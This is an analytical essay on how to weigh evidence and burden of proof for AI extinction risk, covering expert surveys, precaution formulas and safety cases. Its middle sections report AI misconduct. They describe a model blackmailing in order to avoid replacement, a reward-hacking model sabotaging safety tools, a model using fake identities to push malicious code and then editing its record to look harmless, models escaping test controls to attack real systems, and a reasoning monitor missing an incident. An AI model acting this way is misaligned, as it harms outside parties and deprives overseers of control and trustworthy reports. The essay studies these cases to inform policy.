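Thomas uses the example of a fishing net to show where the original argument goes wrong. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only big fish is weak evidence that the pond has no small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the fact that anyone is around to examine the geological record is evidence about how dangerous the past was.

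Thomas's argument seems right for volcanoes and asteroids, where near-misses also leave traces. A commenter on *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that scientists know of few or no near-misses for total extinction. The argument is much less useful for AI. Thomas himself notes that we have little evidence to use when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. Humanity's survival for thousands of years before computers is equally probable whether AI is dangerous or safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The years since then don't add much evidence either, because the usual warning is about systems more capable than any deployed so far.

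### The evidence up to 2023

Survival therefore does not settle the question, and the behaviour of actual AI systems is better evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) surveyed what researchers then knew about unintended goals and power-seeking in AI systems, drawing on published work, a database of examples and interviews with six AI researchers. All six worked on existential risk, so the review did not include the views of sceptical researchers.

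Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system does what its instructions literally reward instead of what its designers wanted. OpenAI rewarded an AI for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle endlessly, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. A healthcare algorithm deployed in 2019 predicted costs as a stand-in for illness, and it rated Black patients as healthier than equally ill white patients because less money had been spent on their care.

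Such failures strongly support the premise that goals are hard to specify, but they are only weak evidence of extinction risk. Schools teach to the test and companies chase badly chosen targets without threatening human survival, and we would expect AI to fail in similar ways even if it were never going to escape control. One study in the review provides a better test. It found that more capable systems departed further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly, as people worried about AI would have predicted.

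Hadshar found the evidence much weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. Researchers had demonstrated it, for example in a maze where the reward had always been in the same corner during training, but Hadshar found no case of real-world harm. It was also hard to tell whether a system had learned the wrong goal or just a poor rule of thumb.

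Power-seeking had strong theoretical support. Mathematicians had proved that, under certain assumptions, most goals make it useful for a system to keep its options open. But Hadshar knew of no convincing example in a real system. Some of the researchers said that current systems might not yet be capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. That explanation is reasonable, but it also meant that the lack of examples would not count against the theory. One of them conceded that the best objection was that people who accepted such arguments would also have to believe "lots of other people saying crazy sounding things".

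### Experiments and incidents since 2025

Much of the evidence missing in 2023 has begun to appear, first in artificial settings. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a simulated company where they faced replacement or a conflict between their goals. The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and other misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios, and that other developers' models behaved similarly. This looks like the self-preservation that the theory predicts, though Anthropic later traced the behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

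If Anthropic's explanation is right, the models were acting out a familiar story, which they might well do even in a world where AI never becomes a threat. The result is therefore only slightly more likely if the extinction claim is true than if it is false. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, which supports the unworried view that developers can correct such faults.

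IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2025 about a model that learned to cheat on the real coding tasks it was trained on. The model then also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. This would be surprising if learning to cheat affected only how a model does its tasks, so the result supports the worried side more than another example of cheating would, though the model was experimental.

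In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing AI models with a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, out of its 43 runs. In the worst case the model submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

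This example fits Hadshar's missing category better than the earlier ones. Nobody told the model to deceive anyone, and it tried to gain access and influence to finish its task. But it did not try to keep power for its own sake or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

Critics can reasonably call the incident a product of the test. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that ship with public models. In a number of runs, mistakes in the setup also led the model to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives a similar account of four other incidents, in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet even though they had been told they were offline. On this reading, the models made an understandable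 mistake and the remedy is better test equipment.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If a model attacked only because it thought its targets were simulated, it should stop when it learns that they may be real. Anthropic tested this in a September 2026 assessment of the four incidents by rerunning parts of them with altered evidence. Mythos 5 did not meaningfully change its behaviour when it saw clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less often when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic had first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but withdrew that judgement and also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

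Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, written in October for AISI. In simulated repeats of its test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were not real. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

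These experiments make it less likely that the behaviour is purely an artefact of testing, but they also fit another reassuring explanation, that AI may simply be an immature technology whose faults engineers find and repair, as they did with early aircraft. Anthropic found only four serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, and in those four it saw no attempt to evade oversight or coordinate with other systems. In AISI's tests, however, a model edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and in one run a model left public messages offering to work with others.

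The likelihood ratio compares how probable incidents like these would be by 2026 in a world heading for extinction with how probable they would be in a world where people keep control of AI. If those probabilities are 80% and 40%, the ratio is 2, and a 5% credence in extinction rises to nearly 10%. Someone who thinks such accidents are normal for any new technology might say 70% instead of 40%, and their credence would then stay below 6%. These figures are invented, but they show why both sides can take the incidents seriously and still disagree about extinction. The incidents don't show that a more capable system would try to kill everyone, or that it would succeed.

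Reports about the same behaviour also overlap. AISI and Anthropic both studied Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers an outlier, so we cannot multiply the likelihood ratios from their reports as if they were independent. But it helps that two organisations examined the AISI incident, because outside checks are rare in this field. Navaie looked at ten AI alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim.

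The incidents offer mixed evidence about monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe either.

It is also unclear whether the problem is shrinking. In Anthropic's simulated repeat of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. But AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why the newer Claude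 models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and a greater awareness of being tested. If training made the difference, the improvement is evidence that developers can correct these faults, but if the models recognised the test, their behaviour in it is a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere.

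## Who bears the burden of proof when errors are costly

The incidents of 2026 have not settled whether AI could cause extinction, but companies and governments still have to decide what to build and what to allow. A burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. People who fear extinction and people who doubt it each place the burden on the other side, and both appeal to principles that most of us accept elsewhere.

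### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had thought that was sure enough, and whether they had consciously considered how sure they needed to be.

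Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes the term from Carl Hempel and distinguishes false positives, which are acceptances of a false hypothesis, from false negatives, which are rejections of a true one. A stricter test produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a more accurate test can reduce both.

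Emergency rooms and criminal courts strike this balance in opposite ways, in an example of Douglas's that Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes. Doctors treat many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients so as to miss as few real ones as possible. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The same calculation covers both. Let M be the harm of a miss, A the harm of a false alarm and p the probability that the hypothesis is true. Acting as if it were true is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

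p > A / (A + M)

If sending a heart-attack patient home is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy person overnight, doctors should admit anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above 1%. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that ratio, a jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt, so it should acquit a defendant it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty.

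Some philosophers object that Rudner confused belief with action. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need only state probabilities and can let others decide how to act on them. Rudner had already replied that stating a probability of 30% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 30%, so scientists must still decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. That reply looks weak, because people can have a degree of belief without first accepting a theory about what it should be. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that defenders such as Douglas have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who objected that the argument fails to distinguish deciding what to believe from deciding how to act.

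Jeffrey's division of labour suits extinction risk well. If researchers raised their probability estimates because extinction would be so bad, and a government then weighed those estimates against how bad it would be, the government would count the severity twice. But this doesn't answer Douglas's point that researchers take inductive risks long before anyone states a probability, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results. Policymakers rarely see those choices. Anthropic made one when it first described its 2026 incidents as closer to operational failures, a judgement it later withdrew. If researchers count every ambiguous test run as an attack, they will raise false alarms, but if they excuse every one, they will miss real attacks. Anyone who uses the resulting figures needs to know which error the researchers were trying harder to avoid.

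### Price's case for a low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre for the study of AI's future, uses the same idea to place the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.
2. Human extinction would be vastly worse than the failures that safety engineers usually guard against.
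3. The probability at which anyone may ignore extinction by AI is therefore extremely low.
4. Some of the field's leading scientists think the probability is much higher than that, and nobody has shown with enough confidence that they are wrong.
5. People should therefore take the danger seriously, and anyone who wants to set it aside bears the burden of proof.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing the crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours against flying in the cold. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

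NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic shuttle failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years before expecting to lose one, but it lost two in 135 flights.

The Thiokol engineers were asking for a delay until the weather got warmer, and even a modest chance of seven deaths was a good enough reason, so they did not need to show that the launch would probably fail. Price concedes that the case for listening to them was unusually clear, because they had designed the system whose failure they predicted. NASA was also about to launch, whereas the AI that people feared in 2023 did not yet exist. We also can't use *Challenger* to estimate how often such warnings are right, because people forget warnings that are followed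 by a safe launch.

The first two premises are hard to reject, but it is less clear how low the bar in the third should be. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk. A 1-in-10-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. Societies accept more than a million road deaths every year in return for being able to travel. A limit as low as Price's therefore needs a reason beyond expected deaths, such as the loss of every future generation, or the view that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

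The fourth premise is stronger than it may look, because few people can be confident enough to meet such a standard. A critic who is 99% sure that AI won't cause extinction still leaves a 1% chance, which is 100,000 times Price's limit. Price is therefore right that "I don't believe it" does not justify ignoring the subject. His conclusion is strong enough to rebut the *Nature* editorial he was answering, which told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but it doesn't establish which precautions to take.

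### When a precaution pays

An earlier calculation, about the smoke alarm, showed that a precaution costing C against a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. That assumed the precaution always works. Suppose instead that a measure removes only a fraction r of the probability p. Without it, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is (1 − r)pL, plus the certain cost C. The measure pays when:

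C + (1 − r)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves C < rpL, so the condition is:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose a measure costs 1 (C), the disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 (L), and the measure removes a tenth of the risk (r = 0.1). The measure is then worth taking if the probability of disaster, p, is above 1%. If it removed all of the risk at the same cost, p would only have to be above 0.1%. If it removed only one part in 2,000, p would have to be above 200%, so the measure would not be worth its cost even if disaster were certain, despite the large potential loss.

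A precaution can also make the disaster more likely by another path. A country that stops its own careful developers, for example, might hand the lead to careless ones elsewhere. If the measure adds a fraction s of the original risk while removing a fraction r, the condition becomes:

p(r − s) > C / L

When s equals r, the left side is zero, and when s is larger, it is negative. The right side is positive for any measure that has a cost, so no value of p satisfies the condition. Even someone certain that AI will kill everyone could have no reason to support a measure that adds as much risk as it removes.

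Critics and campaigners who argue only about p therefore leave out r and s, which also matter to the decision. Even the shuttle engineers relied on them, since waiting for warmer weather would have removed most of the danger from the cold and added almost no new danger.

### The state's burden

The formula treats the decision as if one person bore all the costs and received all the benefits. A government that restricts AI imposes costs on people who may disagree with its reasons. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from this to a burden of proof opposite to Price's, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

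1. In a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. Restrictions on AI limit freedom, and some people lose much more than others. A ban on releasing models openly, for example, mostly hurts those who would use them.
3. The case for such restrictions rests on estimates of existential risk that have no adequate support, so reasonable people can reject them.
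4. The state should therefore not impose the restrictions on that basis.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the tip, but a policymaker who uses a forecast to restrict other people must be able to explain it to them. They say this puts the burden of evidence on those who call for restrictions. They still want governments to act, and they favour policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

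The third premise depends on whether anyone can justify an estimate of p, which is a large, separate question. The first premise is attractive, and one of Price's own examples supports it. He cites criminal courts to show that unequal harms justify an unequal burden of proof, but courts place that burden on the state, the side that wants to take away someone's freedom.

However, the first premise treats the absence of restrictions as neutral. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, it also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably reject its assurance that the danger is small. When experts disagree this much, allowing development relies on a controversial belief just as forbidding it does. Democracies sometimes put the burden of proof on companies rather than the state. For example, regulators forbid a company to sell a new drug until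 it has shown that the drug is acceptably safe, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which in the formula means that s is larger than r. A reader commenting on the essay points out that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader agrees that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible, but adds that it should also help if the risk is high.

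### Three policies

The two burdens of proof conflict much less over measures with small downsides than over those with large ones. The following table applies the formula to three policies, with a ban in two versions. It counts extinction as eight billion deaths and each policy's downsides as the number of deaths that would be equally bad. All the inputs are invented.

| Policy | Cost, in equivalent deaths | Share of risk removed | Share of risk added | Pays if p is above |
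|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report dangerous incidents | 80 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.001% |
| Companies must test models before release | 8,000 | 1% | 0 | 0.01% |
| A ban on more powerful AI that every country keeps | 80 million | 60% | 10% | 2% |
| The same ban, which careless developers evade | 80 million | 30% | 30% | Never |

Incident reporting passes both tests. Under Price's principle, even a small chance of extinction justifies a measure that imposes so little burden, and the state can defend it without mentioning extinction. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and compromised some of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes. Anyone who runs a computer network has reason to want to know about such an incident, whatever they think about human survival. Reports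 can reduce p, and they can also improve the estimate of p by helping to show whether such failures are becoming more common.

Testing before release costs more and may remove less risk than it seems to. OpenAI supports stronger public institutions to carry out such tests, but its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model internally saw failures that existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build better tests, which supports repeated testing. Testing before release also comes too late for dangers that arise earlier. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

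Whether testing meets Narayanan and Kapoor's standard depends on what regulators test for. Almost everyone accepts the grounds for checking whether a model helps people break into computers, but a government would find it harder to justify blocking a release because the model might one day seek power. Testing could also increase the risk if people became careless after a model passed, in which case the zero in the table would be too low.

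The two principles really conflict over the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject it because it would impose enormous burdens for reasons that many reasonable people do not accept. Price's principle sets a low bar for taking a danger seriously, but not for every response to it, so it does not settle whether to support a ban. On the figures in the table, someone who puts the risk at 5% should support a ban that every country keeps and oppose one that careless developers evade. If losing the benefits that a ban would prevent were as bad as 800 million deaths, the threshold for supporting the first would rise from 2% to 20%, and the same person should oppose both.

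Requiring evidence that reasonable people cannot reject has a serious drawback. If Kovarik and colleagues are right that current methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it is real, supporters of a ban could never meet that standard in time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimates could in theory become reliable enough to guide policy, but they don't expect it. Their rule protects people from needless restrictions but also blocks necessary ones. Criminal courts are right to accept a similar tradeoff, and it may be right for AI too, but a wrongful acquittal doesn't endanger everyone alive, as a failure to restrict dangerous AI could.

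### Pascal's mugging

The thresholds in the table fall if extinction counts as worse than eight billion deaths. If the loss of future generations makes extinction a thousand times worse, the ban that every country obeys is worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 50,000. As L grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero, and a tiny probability seems to justify almost anything.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In the thought experiment behind the name, an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an astronomically large reward tomorrow in return. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a minuscule probability gives more than the wallet is worth, so the man apparently ought to hand over the wallet.

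Some people who worry about AI argue like this. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) responds to those who think superintelligence is almost impossible. He multiplies the tiniest probability by "the infinite value of the Universe". Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

An infinite loss makes the formula useless, because it supports opposite actions equally well. Yampolskiy also suggests that safe superintelligence could solve all the other threats to human existence. If so, stopping AI and building it quickly each have some chance of preventing an infinite loss, so the formula gives both an infinite value.

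Price replies that the objection is reasonable in principle but irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". This seems right for anyone who accepts estimates such as Hubinger's 10%. Someone who buys insurance because they think there is a one-in-ten chance of a house fire is not making the mistake the objection describes. However, the argument then depends on those estimates being roughly correct, so critics who think the true figure is one in a million can still raise the objection. Price's aviation limit does not answer these critics either, because one in a million is ten times higher than that limit.

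He also says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. That is one reason to treat a shuttle engineer differently from a mugger, and the r and s of the formula give another. The Thiokol engineers could explain how a delay would make the launch safer. The mugger's victim has no evidence that paying is more likely than refusing to bring about something wonderful, so r and s are equally unknown and the argument for paying fails. Someone who wants to slow AI down because of a very small risk must likewise show that doing so would reduce the risk more than it increased it. A rough argument may be enough if the probability is 10%, but at one in a billion, our uncertainty about side effects would be larger than the reduction in risk we were trying to achieve.

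### Asking developers to prove safety

The burden could also fall on the companies that build AI. Yampolskiy argues that AI is like any other product, so its makers must show that it is safe whatever it can do, however it learns, and wherever and for however long people use it. He admits that this is a very high standard, like proving that a particular pit bull is safe with everyone, which people have long known to be impractical. He thinks the best we can hope for is to show some non-zero probability of safe behaviour.

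If no developer can meet the standard, imposing it amounts to a ban. Its supporters then need to justify the losses and side effects of a ban, and cannot defend the standard as an ordinary product rule. Ordinary product rules are less strict. Makers of drugs and aircraft must show that their products are safe enough, and regulators approve them knowing that some will hurt people.

A safety case is a more practical way to put the burden on developers. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes safety cases, which assess one system, from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which are policies for a whole organisation. Developers could use a safety case to decide whether to deploy a system, and regulators could use it to check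 whether the developer has met regulatory requirements. Writing the argument out also makes its weak points easier to find.

A developer might argue that a system lacks one of the conditions for loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, which are capability, propensity and opportunity. Evidence from 2026 makes each of these arguments harder to defend, especially the one about propensity, since a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

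OpenAI has moved in this direction. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training through trial and reward) on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside research and another before its release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

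This places the burden where Yampolskiy wants it, with a standard that a developer might meet. But OpenAI also decides whether its own evidence is good enough. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These reviewers may be honest and well informed, but the burden of proof protects the public less than it would if an independent body judged the evidence.

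Independent judges would also need definite claims to judge. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who worked on the evaluation group METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, finds companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. No company has made public claims that cover all the important questions about loss of control. She therefore thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and tell rigorous investigators from those who are too friendly to the company.

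Even with a good safety case, a developer could not show that the risk is below Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. Suppose the developer's argument implies a risk that low, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a mistake alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom's general point that the chance of error in an assessment often matters more than the low risk it reports. A regulator who required safety cases to meet Price's limit would have to reject every one for a system that might be able to cause extinction.

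### Waiting for better evidence

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" that policymakers face when a risk is uncertain. If they act early, on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a danger that develops quickly may arrive before they are ready.

The threshold formula can be extended to show when waiting makes sense. Suppose that within a year new evidence will settle whether a measure is needed, and that there is a probability w that it will turn out to be unnecessary. Waiting saves the cost C with probability w. It also gives up a year of protection, which is worth (r − s)qL if q is the probability of disaster during that year. Waiting is therefore better when:

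q < wC / ((r − s)L)

With w at one half and the table's figures for a ban that every country keeps, waiting is better than banning AI if the risk in the coming year is below 1%. For incident reporting, waiting is better only if that risk is below 1 in 200,000. Someone can therefore consistently support requiring reports now but want to wait before banning AI. Paul Christiano's estimate for the coming year is closer to 10% than to 1%, which would favour the ban. However, he was estimating the chance of a takeover, which would be less bad than extinction if people survived it. The calculation also overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that decisive evidence will arrive within a year, and it may arrive later or never.

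Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They note that in earlier debates about tobacco and fossil fuels, industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks. For measures such as incident reporting, this largely avoids the dilemma of whether to act before there is enough evidence, because a lack of evidence becomes a reason to adopt them at once. It doesn't help with a ban, whose supporters still have to say how much evidence would be enough.

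Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, recommend making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected kind of defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many kinds of defence in addition to aligning the models. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but warn that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake also does harm, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, which could give early warning that progress is about to speed up. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written.

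Resilience meets the legitimacy standard well. Secure software and faster vaccine production, for instance, would be worth having even if AI posed no threat of extinction, and they could reduce the damage if someone used AI to attack a power grid or create a pathogen. They would help less against an AI that could study the defences and plan around them, the case that most worries people like Yampolskiy. Whether resilience is enough therefore depends on how likely that case is.

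## What experts' extinction probabilities are worth

Nobody can measure the chance that AI will kill everyone, so people who need a figure usually ask experts, who disagree widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun considers it effectively zero. Surveying thousands of researchers keeps one extreme estimate from determining the figure, but it doesn't make the figure reliable if none of them is in a position to know.

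### Where the 5% figure comes from

The most quoted estimate, 5%, comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered them $50 and described the subject only as the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those whose addresses worked.

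AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause and deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
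| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, with as many people above it as below. The means are much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question's wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, so answers varied widely around the 5% median.

The survey questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction, but headlines reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, lead researcher Katja Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. She adds that there is some evidence it was only a small part.

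The answers are also three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) asked 241 AI models the first question in the table and still used the 2023 answers for comparison. The models' typical answer was about 10%. Models learn from text that people wrote, quite possibly including articles about this survey, so their answers add little independent evidence.

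*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour that because they worry about unemployment or cyberattacks, so we can't infer from this result what probability the researchers give to extinction.

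### Different questions, different answers

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 of the replies. When asked to name their biggest worry about AI in their own words, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. In a separate question, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

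Both surveys can be right, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance but is certain that misinformation will spread may well name misinformation. The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It filed another 4.0% under alignment and control, 2.0% under advanced AI, 1.6% under unspecified fears about safety and 1.0% under disempowerment, so up to 12% may have had something like loss of control in mind. The team says in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is not the full story.

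Field also avoided probabilities and asked experts how far they agreed with a list of statements. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, 111 took part. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but a campaigner and a critic could each quote a large percentage from the same survey.

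About 63% of the experts in Field's study had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any aim gives an AI the same intermediate goals. The experts who were least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Field suggests that learning the arguments may make people worry, but the correlation could also arise because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

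Who is asked can affect the estimates even more than which question is asked. In February 2026, leaders in AI safety who were about to attend a summit on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. One of them put extinction alone below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was the larger risk. Few people devote a career to preventing a disaster whose risk they consider negligible, so we would expect a high figure from this group whether or not the danger is real.

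An audience at a public event at Harvard gave even higher answers to a version of AI Impacts' first question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40% to 60% band and attributes the gap partly to the audience's self-selection. The wording and date also differed, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold difference came from who was asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get more careful answers from a standing panel, called LEAP. It includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy think tanks, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 such experts. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills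 more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert answered:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the probability of a catastrophe, not of extinction, if a particular scenario comes true. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. The wording that the panel first saw in 2025 said that human-run laboratories would still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs. Since the mathematical proofs of 2026, this no longer seems to describe our world, so the 2% figure is less relevant than it was. The rapid scenario requires AI to match the best people at physical tasks too, so events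 may not fit that one either.

The panel's answers can't be read directly as probabilities for the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would, looking back in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, but presented the answers as the chance of each scenario. A panellist who was 60% sure of progress so rapid that nobody could deny it might reasonably have answered 60% or 100%. After critics pointed this out, the institute reworded its results in *Introducing LEAP*.

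Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts whose answers look much more alarming, but these experts could count a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, they saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk.

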